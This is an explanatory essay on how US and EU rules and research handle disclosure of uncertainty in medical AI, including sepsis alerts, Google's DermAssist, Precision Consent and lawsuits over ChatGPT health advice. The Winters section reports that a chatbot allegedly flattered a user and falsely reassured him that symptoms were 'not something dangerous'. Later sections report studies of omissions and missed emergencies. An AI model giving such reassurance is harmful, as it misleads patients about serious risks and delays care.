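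None of this applies to Anna's sepsis alert. The FDA counts software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm as a device, because a hurried clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm. The FDA also says that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The hypothetical chest-pain tool would be a device for the same reason. Software can avoid device regulation if it predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but not if it predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. An app that advises Anna at home is also a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk products.

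The FDA's logic is reasonable, since disclosure can replace official scrutiny only if someone has time to use it, but time may not be enough. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a study in which incorrect AI suggestions drew radiologists reading mammograms towards the wrong diagnosis, whatever their level of experience. The radiologists could have checked the suggestions against the images in front of them.

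### Labels for devices

The developer of the sepsis program has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, but the agency has not finished its general advice on describing AI in such products. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is marked "Not for Implementation". It includes an example model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, testing and limits. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is one of the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

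A doctor could learn from a model card that only one alert in five is correct. The card can't show that Anna's lactate is missing, because the developer writes it before she falls ill. Only the program can report that, when it produces the alert.

The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI, the kind that writes text. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use it, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The agency plans to draft guidance during the same fiscal year.

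### A certification rule in its last weeks

Anna's alert comes from the hospital's electronic records, which brings in a second federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC is part of the US health department and runs a certification programme for record software. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

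Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users specific facts about any predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, counts 31 of these "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists unsuitable uses and descriptions of the training and test data. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* gives sepsis prediction as an example of what the rule covers and says it will probably also cover language models that support clinical decisions.

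The doctor on duty could therefore look up how often the program's alerts are wrong, but this might take several clicks, because the developer can provide the attributes by "direct display, drill down, or link out". The attributes describe the tool, not the patient, and nobody has to show them to Anna.

ONC has abolished this requirement, but the change has not yet taken effect. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. The rule removes the source attributes and a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. In other respects, ONC cut less than it had planned. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation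 and FHIR-First Interoperability* describes a proposal to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removed only 14.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule on average performance. Article 13 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. These instructions would go to Anna's hospital, not to her.

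Article 86 gives individuals a right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that affect them. Ankolekar presents this as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. But few patients may be able to use it, because the article covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients but not medical devices in general. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk instead because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment before sale. A program that reads Anna's lung scan or warns of sepsis on the ward would therefore usually come under Article 13 but not Article 86.

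Neither article applies to such software yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those in products that already have their own safety laws, according to the European Parliament's summary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the general date had been 2 August 2026, and that a grace period protects some systems that reach the market before the new dates.

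Two older laws apply in the meantime. EU medical device law requires manufacturers to describe a device's performance and remaining risks in its instructions for use, and the AI Act lets them combine the paperwork for both laws. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions "based solely on automated processing". Ankolekar points out that because a doctor usually makes the final decision, the human oversight meant to protect patients also weakens their claim to an explanation. An autonomous tool such as IDx-DR might come within the regulation more easily.

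Even a patient with a right to an explanation might not hear about uncertainty, because neither EU law specifies what a meaningful explanation has to contain. A hospital could truthfully tell Anna that the sepsis program used her temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and never mention the lactate value that it had filled in. Ankolekar imagines a scan program that gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and highlights part of the image. When the patient asks why, the radiologist realises that she cannot say. Ankolekar proposes a more useful explanation, which would cover the tool's recommendation, its confidence and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the patient's other options. The hospital could then check whether the patient had understood.

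### State laws on disclosing AI use

Several American states require disclosure to patients, but mostly of the fact that a clinic uses AI. Texas has the broadest duty of the states described here, and the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care* discusses two of its laws. Senate Bill 1188 allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients that they use it. It took effect on 1 September 2025, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. House Bill 149 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires providers to clearly disclose AI use in diagnosis or treatment when they first provide care, with limited exceptions for emergencies, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures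 to Patients* explains.

If Anna's hospital were in Texas, it would normally tell her about the AI when she arrived. The sepsis program would not have produced a result yet, so the notice could not include any doubt about her result. Virginia's Lyme warning is similar in this respect.

California's main law, *AB 3030* (2024), applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical matters. Inside Privacy's *California Enacts Health AI Bill and Protections for Neural Data* quotes its requirement for a disclaimer telling the patient that generative AI produced the communication. The message must also explain how to contact a human. No disclaimer is needed if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message first.

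That exemption depends on whether a human reviewed the message, regardless of how certain the message is. If a chatbot wrote to Anna that her scan was "clear" and a doctor approved the message after a glance, she would receive no disclaimer. She would receive one with an unreviewed message that carefully and accurately explained what the scan could miss.

A second California law, AB 489, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers and deployers from using words or design elements that falsely suggest a patient is dealing with a licensed professional, as Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules* explains. Like the duty in *Darnley*, it does not require anyone to volunteer doubts.

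State legislatures added to these laws in 2026. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 health AI bills, of which 29 became law in 20 states. Seven states regulated consumer chatbots, and several required disclaimers telling people they are dealing with AI.

Telling Anna that AI was used lets her ask questions or request a human opinion, and she may care about its use for reasons unrelated to accuracy. But it is a poor substitute for telling her about uncertainty. If a scan program and a radiologist together miss fewer cancers than a radiologist alone, the notice goes to the patients with the more reliable results. A doctor who has serious doubts about a diagnosis but used no software has nothing to disclose under these laws.

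### What Anna and her doctor would receive

The table applies the main rules to the sepsis alert, as if Anna were in a hospital that each one covers.

| Rule | The doctor on duty | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Nothing, because an urgent alert cannot qualify for the exemption | Nothing |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Average performance, if the developer chooses to follow the draft | No duty yet |
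| Certification rule, until 28 December 2026 | Average performance, possibly behind a link | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Average performance, in the hospital's instructions for use | Usually no right to an explanation |
| Texas laws | Nothing | Notice that her care involves AI |
| California's AB 3030 | Nothing | A disclaimer, if generative AI writes to her about the alert and no clinician reviews the message |

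The table would be almost the same for an imaging alert. The FDA would regulate the software as a device because it analyses an image, even if the radiologist had plenty of time to check its output.

Under these rules, nobody has to tell the doctor that Anna's lactate is missing. A good developer might show the gap anyway, and an experienced doctor might notice it. But the FDA's recommendation to show such gaps applies only under an exemption that urgent software can't use. If the software is regulated as a device, the FDA can instead examine it before sale and may catch poor handling of missing data. This helps protect patients in general, but the doctor still wouldn't learn from it that Anna's lactate is missing.

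Suppose instead that the program had scored her just below its threshold. It would have sent no alert, and the doctor might have taken that as reassurance even though the program misses three in ten cases of sepsis. A warning printed on each alert would not help here. The doctor would need to know the miss rate beforehand, and the certification rule at least makes it available until 28 December.

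### The case for light requirements

ONC's most specific argument, according to Nonalgorithmic, is its finding that clinicians, the intended readers of the model cards, rarely opened them while caring for patients. ONC also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. In the final rule, ONC adds that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the department estimates savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, not only the AI disclosures.

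The FDA gave similar reasons for its January guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote its commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes complaints that the 2022 version imposed conditions not in the statute and held back useful software.

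Industry groups mostly agree. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of electronic records, welcomed much of HTI-5. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to helpful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber still supports the FDA's idea of judging a tool by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The EU's delay had a more practical purpose, to have technical standards and support ready before the duties begin.

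The point about unread labels, which patients' reactions to boilerplate warnings support, is a stronger argument against the way ONC's rule delivered the information than against disclosure itself. Developers could put the facts behind a link, and the facts were the same for every patient, so a doctor who had read them once had little reason to open them again. A line on the alert reading "lactate not measured" would take a second to read and change from patient to patient. ONC could have moved the most useful facts onto the screen instead of dropping them all.

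Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, some because hospital purchasing and safety teams also use the information to choose tools and check developers' promises. ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap, because much of the decision-support software in electronic records falls outside device regulation. The FDA still recommends what clinicians should be able to see in that software, but no agency checks before it is sold that the developer has followed the recommendations.

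From 28 December, a hospital that wants the source attributes will have to ask for them in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people to read the answers, and its doctors may get the same alert about Anna with no way to find out how often it is wrong.

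## Google's skin app and the proposal for personalised warnings

People who use a medical app at home have no purchasing team or doctor to help them, so they depend on the company offering it to explain its limits. Google faced this problem with DermAssist, a skin app it previewed in May 2021.

Google's *Using AI to help find answers to common skin conditions* (2021) describes an app in which a user would take three photographs of a skin, hair or nail problem and answer questions about skin type and symptoms. The app would then list possible matches from 288 conditions, with dermatologist-reviewed information. MedCity News' *Google unveils tool for checking skin conditions* (2021) adds that the app would highlight potentially serious conditions such as melanoma, and would mark cases where the algorithm was still "learning" and might be less certain. Google had therefore already designed a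 simple warning about the individual user's result.

### No diagnosis, but "on par" with dermatologists

In *Direct-to-Consumer AI Health Services*, Chia, Beck and colleagues (2026) compare the warnings on the DermAssist website with the marketing around them. Google designed the app for "people not seeking a diagnosis" and stated prominently that it "does not provide a medical diagnosis". But on the same site Google offered "a whole new way to help identify your skin conditions", and in its announcement it claimed accuracy "on par with U.S. board-certified dermatologists". The site also mentioned the app's CE mark, which indicates compliance with European rules. Manufacturers award this mark themselves for devices in the lowest risk class, such as DermAssist.

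In a June 2021 article reproduced by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, a Google spokesperson likened the app to a search engine. Bradley Thompson, a lawyer at the firm, commented that the "on par" claim suggested something "at least comparable to what a human physician can do". Someone who photographs a rash, answers questions about it and reads a list of diseases is presumably seeking a diagnosis.

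Chia and colleagues date the app's withdrawal to 2024 and note that Google gave no public reason. MDedge's *Are AI-powered skin-check tools on the horizon for dermatologists, PCPs?* reports that a spokesperson had already said in 2023 that the app was not publicly available. Chia and colleagues regard the withdrawal as a setback for innovation, but Google also offered a skin search through Lens, its image-search tool. Tech Brew's *Google wants to help you ID that weird rash with AI* (2023) reports that Google added the feature in June 2023. A year later, Google's *How we’re using AI to connect people to health information* announced that it was available in more than 150 countries, with a notice that its results are "informational only and not a diagnosis".

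### One test case with the darkest skin

The "on par" claim comes from a study by Google's own researchers. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the software, which covered 26 common conditions. On 963 test cases, its first suggestion was correct 67% of the time, compared with 63% for dermatologists and 45% for primary care doctors. The dermatologists worked from photographs and a standard set of facts about each patient, which put them at a disadvantage because they could not examine the patient.

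Chia and colleagues take the following figures from the published version of the study. The cases are grouped by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the palest skin (I) to the darkest (VI).

| Skin type | Training cases | Test cases | First suggestion correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: Pale white | 46 | 9 | 78% | 56% to 100% |
| II: Fair | 2,807 | 383 | 83% | 79% to 87% |
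| III: Darker white | 6,641 | 2,412 | 82% | 81% to 84% |
| IV: Light brown | 5,040 | 724 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| V: Brown | 510 | 101 | 84% | 77% to 91% |
| VI: Dark brown or black | 46 | 1 | 100% | Not meaningful |

The software scored 100% for the darkest skin because it got its only test case right. By a standard exact method, the 95% confidence interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the result is almost uninformative. A single accuracy figure for all users would hide this, because almost two-thirds of the test cases were type III skin.

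Chia and colleagues attribute the wider intervals to limited training data, but an interval's width depends mainly on the number of test cases. Type III had about 24 times as many test cases as type V, and its interval is about a fifth as wide. Limited training data can make a tool less accurate, but nobody can tell whether it has without enough test cases. Chia and colleagues cite several studies in which skin software was less accurate on dark skin. The table shows no such drop for brown skin, but 101 cases are too few to rule out a modest one.

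The figures also depend on what counts as correct. They resemble the results in Liu and colleagues' preprint under a lenient measure, which accepts a match with any one of three dermatologists. When the software had to match the dermatologists' combined view, its accuracy in the preprint fell from 83% to 71% overall, and from 78% to 56% for the palest skin.

### From the clinic to the bedroom

Medical assistants and trained nurses took the photographs in Liu and colleagues' study. The researchers then excluded cases showing more than one skin condition and cases that most of the reviewing dermatologists considered impossible to diagnose, for example because of poor image quality. If Anna photographs a mole on her own shoulder by lamplight, she may produce the kind of image the researchers excluded.

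Engineers call this mismatch between test data and real use a domain shift. Chia and colleagues warn that it can invalidate an accuracy figure and the interval around it, so even the well-tested 82% for type III skin might not hold at home. Home users also have a different mix of problems from the study's patients, most of whom had seen a clinician who wanted a dermatologist's opinion.

Some evidence suggests that taking the photographs is difficult. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, tested a different app, SkinVision, with 50 patients at three Dutch general practices. Only 22 could use it alone, 24 needed help, and four could not get a result even with a researcher's help. Most of the 24 had tried it at the practice, not at home. The Hospitalist reports that the FDA considered a similar change of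 setting for a hypothetical skin tool and thought that moving it from clinicians to patients could create "many new, unconsidered risks" and would need a new application.

### Precision Consent

Chia and colleagues base their proposal on the provider's duty of care. Under negligence law, contract and consumer statutes, a company that offers a health app must take reasonable care over how well the app works and what the company tells users about it. The company must take more care when the possible harm is greater. They argue that a company breaches this duty if it leads its intended users to expect too much of the app, and that DermAssist potentially fell below the standard.

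Chia and colleagues then look to doctors' duties to decide what the company should disclose. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that a doctor should have mentioned a 1-in-14,000 risk of blindness because the patient had made clear that she particularly feared it. *Montgomery* also tied disclosure to the individual patient. A generic warning would not satisfy a doctor's duty, so they argue that a company doing a doctor's job should not rely on one either.

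This last step is an argument about what the law should require, since both cases concern doctors. A duty not to mislead, like the hospital's in *Darnley*, would better support a complaint about Google's mixed messages, but it would not require a company to personalise its warnings.

Chia and colleagues call their proposal Precision Consent. If Anna photographed her mole with an app that followed it, the app would work in three steps:

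1. It estimates how uncertain its result is. If a reasonable person would consider the result too risky to rely on, it gives none and advises her to see a professional.
2. If it gives a result, it also shows its accuracy for people like her, based on characteristics such as skin tone, age and gender.
3. It asks how much worse she considers a missed cancer than a false alarm, and adjusts its threshold to match.

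The third step is to calculate the threshold for flagging a mole. Flagging makes sense if the probability of cancer times the harm of missing it exceeds the probability that the mole is not cancer times the harm of a false alarm. The threshold is therefore the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. The usual default of 50% treats both errors as equally bad. If Anna considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold is 1 in 20, or 5%. An app that gave her mole an 8% chance of being cancer would flag it at her threshold but call it non-cancerous at the default.

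This is the most attractive part of the proposal because it lets the patient make a value judgement that Washington's *Davies* rule could leave to a hospital or software company.

### Confident errors where data are thin

All three steps depend on the software's estimates, which are least reliable for the users who most need a warning. If the true chance that Anna's mole is cancer were 10% but the app estimated 1%, it would not flag the mole even at her cautious 5% threshold. Its confidence in that estimate might also be too high for it to abstain.

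Chia and colleagues recognise this danger and propose that the software detect images unlike those in its training data and alert the user. That would help, but the detector could also miss an unfamiliar image. A developer could use a simpler safeguard for skin type. DermAssist asked users for their skin type, so Google could have warned everyone with type VI skin, regardless of the software's confidence, that it had tested the software on only one such case.

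The second step has a more basic problem. Chia and colleagues want to show each user "a single percentage number", which they expect to be lower for people under-represented in the training data. But in their own table, a user with the darkest skin would see 100%, and one with brown skin would see a higher figure than most white users. They explain why the 100% is meaningless, yet their proposal leaves out the interval that would show this. The user with the darkest skin would avoid seeing that figure only if the app abstained in the first step.

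*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) suggests giving groups their own performance data, but cautions that these data become less reliable as groups get smaller. Dividing the 101 test cases with brown skin by sex and five age bands, for example, would leave about ten in each group. The result would still be a group average, not a measure of the doubt about Anna's mole.

Accuracy is a poor measure to personalise. Chia and colleagues describe a model from outside medicine that detected only one of 898 positive cases but was still 94.6% accurate, because nearly all the cases were negative. If Anna's app rates her mole low risk, she needs to know how many people with that rating turned out to have cancer, and how many people like her the developer tested the app on.

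Abstaining is safer when data are thin, but the people the developer had left out would then have to find care elsewhere. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) point out in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* that including under-represented groups can harm them when a tool works materially worse for them. Refusing them a result is therefore defensible temporarily, but a developer that relies on it permanently has little reason to collect the missing data.

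### What consent could excuse

Chia and colleagues accept that an app may offer a lower standard of care than a doctor if users understand this and agree to it. They give the serious reason that specialists are scarce and some people would otherwise get no care at all. But a company could use the same consent as a defence. If Anna chose a high threshold because she disliked false alarms, and the app then missed a melanoma, the company could argue that she had accepted that risk.

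They reply that consent has limits. An app must reach a reasonable standard of accuracy before it goes on sale, and no amount of information can justify one that is unsuitable in any circumstances. The first step of their proposal is meant to enforce this by withholding results that are too uncertain. But the company would decide how much uncertainty is too much, and each withheld result makes its product less useful. Consent therefore works better alongside an outside check than in place of one. A rival proposal, Technical University of Munich's *Should Dermatologists Recommend Direct-to-Consumer App-Based Remote Diagnostics?*, relies more on such checks. It would endorse apps only in rigorously vetted cases, with regulatory approval and measures against bias, and would combine them with ordinary care.

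### Would users act on a warning?

Chia and colleagues cite the Dutch pilot as a sign that people may rely too much on AI. Of the 28 patients with a benign lesion and a low-risk rating from SkinVision, 15 (54%) said the result would reassure them enough to cancel their doctor's appointment. Their answers show that an app's rating can affect whether people seek care, but not that their trust was misplaced, since all 15 had harmless lesions. Smak Gregoor and colleagues, whose study SkinVision funded, suggest that such cancellations could reduce doctors' workload.

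What people do when the app wrongly reassures them matters more, but the pilot included only one such patient. The app rated that patient's precancerous lesion low-risk, and the patient still intended to see the doctor. The study also recorded only what patients said they would do, and it did not compare different warnings.

A much larger experiment suggests that better information about a condition may not lead to better decisions. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a Google study in which 2,345 people imagined that a patient's skin problem was their own. The researchers randomised them to use ordinary search tools, an AI tool that suggested conditions, or the same tool with suggestions from a panel of dermatologists. The AI tool raised the share who named the condition correctly from 8% to 23%, but it did not significantly improve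 their choice of what to do next. Of those using the AI tool, 30% chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have, compared with 27% of those using ordinary search. Even with the dermatologists' suggestions, the share who chose the right next step rose only from 60% to 63.5%.

Chia and colleagues expect one personal figure to work better than fine print, and they note that abstention requires no technical understanding. Both points are plausible, but Chia and colleagues describe Precision Consent as theoretical and leave its implementation to further research. The Google experiment also suggests a gap in the proposal, because an accuracy figure would not tell Anna what to do about her mole. Chia and colleagues offer their three steps as illustrations, so a developer could add safety-netting. An app that gave Anna a low-risk rating could advise her to see a doctor if the mole grew,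 bled or changed colour, which would help her even if she ignored the percentage.

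## General chatbots: lawsuits and tests of medical advice

People can ask a general chatbot about any symptom without taking photographs or filling in a form. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in January 2026 that 40 million people a day ask the chatbot about healthcare, according to *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News. On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him.

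Winters's account comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) and has not been tested at trial. He says several doctors largely dismissed his symptoms before he was diagnosed with a bowel condition and chronic prostatitis in 2024. That June he began using GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In October he asked why his thigh kept going numb. The reply listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. He alleges that this kind of advice became rarer and then disappeared as his conversations grew longer and more personal.

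In June 2025 Winters had several dizzy spells, one so bad that he had to abandon a sermon. Emergency medics examined him and said he seemed stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. When he asked what to do if he "crashed" again, it gave him a faith-themed plan that didn't mention a doctor or an emergency room. When he later described tenderness in his groin, ChatGPT called it "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut trouble and "not something dangerous".

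On 13 July he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. He survived. His doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused the clots, and that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness.

### The legal claims

None of Winters's eight claims is for lack of informed consent. In four, he alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product. Two of these concern its design, including its flattering tone and its memory of past conversations, and two concern OpenAI's failure to warn users, since the only standing warning was a small label reading "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." He also alleges unfair business practices and invasion of privacy, and accuses Altman personally of cutting short the safety testing.

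The remaining claim is that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. California bars unlicensed people from practising medicine, and Winters argues that breaking this law creates a presumption of negligence, which OpenAI would have to rebut. He also relies on AB 489, the California law against AI that poses as a licensed professional. That part of the claim has a weakness, because AB 489 took effect nearly six months after his embolism.

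The older licensing law applied at the time, but a court would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a question. Even if it does, the offence has little to do with uncertainty, because the chatbot would have been unlicensed whether it told Winters not to worry or correctly warned him about a clot and sent him to hospital.

Two other suits concern advice about drugs. In May 2026 the parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to take a dangerous combination of drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* lists wrongful death among their claims. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that in October David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, alleged that ChatGPT had helped him choose medications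 and doses before he was hospitalised with mental health problems.

Courts have decided little so far. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February order in which a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, mostly about delusions and self-harm. Families in such cases were still litigating at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that in an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida let claims over design and failure to warn proceed but did not decide whether a chatbot is a "product", and that the parties then settled.

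### If a doctor had given the same advice

If a doctor had given Winters the same advice, his case would be stronger than Anna's in one important way. The doctors in *Jandre* and *Taylor* did not mention a dangerous disease, and the disease caused the harm. If Winters's doctors are right, the advice itself caused some of the harm, because weeks in a recliner can cause clots. His complaint would then be much closer to *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*, which concerned the undisclosed risks of something a doctor recommended. Even Justice Roggensack, who dissented in *Jandre* because nothing the doctor recommended had caused the injury, might have accepted it.

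ChatGPT also allegedly reassured Winters, who says he repeatedly asked whether it was certain he did not need professional help. A doctor who answered "not something dangerous" without any way of knowing would probably breach the American Law Institute's proposed duty to answer questions truthfully. The answer would also be misleading in the sense of *Darnley*, the hospital receptionist case.

It is harder to say whether the chatbot had "considered" a clot. Under the Singapore court's test, a doctor who never thought of a disease has nothing to disclose. Nothing in the complaint suggests that ChatGPT's replies mentioned a clot and dismissed it. But a language model may leave a disease out of one answer and list it when asked about it directly. OpenAI could test this, as a court cannot with a doctor, by giving GPT-4o the same conversation again, adding the question "Could this be a blood clot?",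 and recording the answers. If most of them were "yes", it would be artificial to say the system had no information about the clot.

OpenAI has a serious argument about causation. The medics had also failed to find anything urgent, members of Winters's church had urged him to go to hospital, and his wife is a nurse. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Reuters that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. *Darnley* offers a partial response to this argument, because a patient's decision does not defeat the claim when bad information made that decision predictable. But Winters would still have to show that a better answer from the chatbot would have led him to go to hospital in time.

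### How often chatbots leave something out

One lawsuit can't show how common such answers are. The most detailed evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), whose revised version includes tests from May and June 2026. The researchers turned 100 questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists into test cases, changing the identifying details. Each case had a long list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug or arranging follow-up. Three doctors independently rated each of the 4,249 actions for how much it would help or harm the patient. An AI model then scored each system's answer against these ratings, and its scores agreed with doctors' scores about as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

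The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that all three doctors said could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, where the answer left out something the patient needed. The four clinical tools made the fewest severe errors.

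These omissions resemble the ultrasound that nobody mentioned to Thomas Jandre. A patient given a wrong instruction can look it up or ask a pharmacist. But Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one, so the patient has no reason to check.

The figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. The strict scoring often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors might not expect in a specialist's reply. Follow-up advice includes safety-netting, though, so these omissions can still matter to patients. The cases were also written questions from doctors about mostly non-urgent problems, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain.

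Wu and colleagues also changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases. The answer Anna got could therefore depend partly on what else she mentioned, much as a patient's estimated cancer risk in the ovarian tumour experiment depended on choices the model's builders made.

Fewer studies have tested chatbots on patients' own questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old.

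### What people do with the answers

As part of the same research, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The doctors did better when they had access to AI, but they often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4 and still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI. Those who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case on average.

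Members of the public using chatbots do much worse than the chatbots alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. The models alone were right about where to seek care 56.3% of the time, and their users less than 44.2%.

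The problem arose partly because people left out important symptoms and partly because they did not always use the chatbot's suggestions. The illnesses were imagined, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. Still, a test that gives a chatbot a complete case in one message measures something different from what Anna would experience. Even if the chatbot's answer includes a statement of doubt, such as "this could also be your heart," it may not affect her decision.

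Winters used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but finding out requires repeating the experiment with real users, since higher scores on exam questions would not have predicted the Oxford result.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that lets users upload medical records. *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested its advice on how urgently to seek care. Doctors wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each case in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses.

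ChatGPT Health recommended care less urgent than an emergency department in just over half of the emergency cases. It handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well but did worse when the danger was less obvious. For example, it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. In some versions of the cases, a friend or relative played down the symptoms, which tended to make the advice less urgent in borderline cases.

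That last finding applies to Anna, who already thinks she strained a muscle while moving house. If she includes that theory in her question, the answer may lean towards it. An attentive doctor would treat her explanation as one possibility and still ask about her heart.

But the 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so one badly handled emergency could account for up to 16 of the failures. The share missed in ordinary use could be quite different. Tech Justice Law also goes beyond the study's finding when it describes ChatGPT Health's crisis alerts as less reliable in more acute medical crises. The finding was about users with suicidal thoughts, who were shown a crisis message less reliably when they described a specific method.

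### A label on every answer

OpenAI could reply that it does disclose uncertainty, because it warns every user in a label that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The warning is true, but it is as general as Virginia's Lyme notice.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about chest pain, and 50 of the answers leave out something dangerous.

| What the chatbot displays | Users who see a warning | Dangerous answers among them | Dangerous answers among the rest |
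|---|---|---|---|
| The same label on every answer | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | None left |
| A warning only where the answer is doubtful | 100 | 40 (40%) | 10 of 900 (1.1%) |

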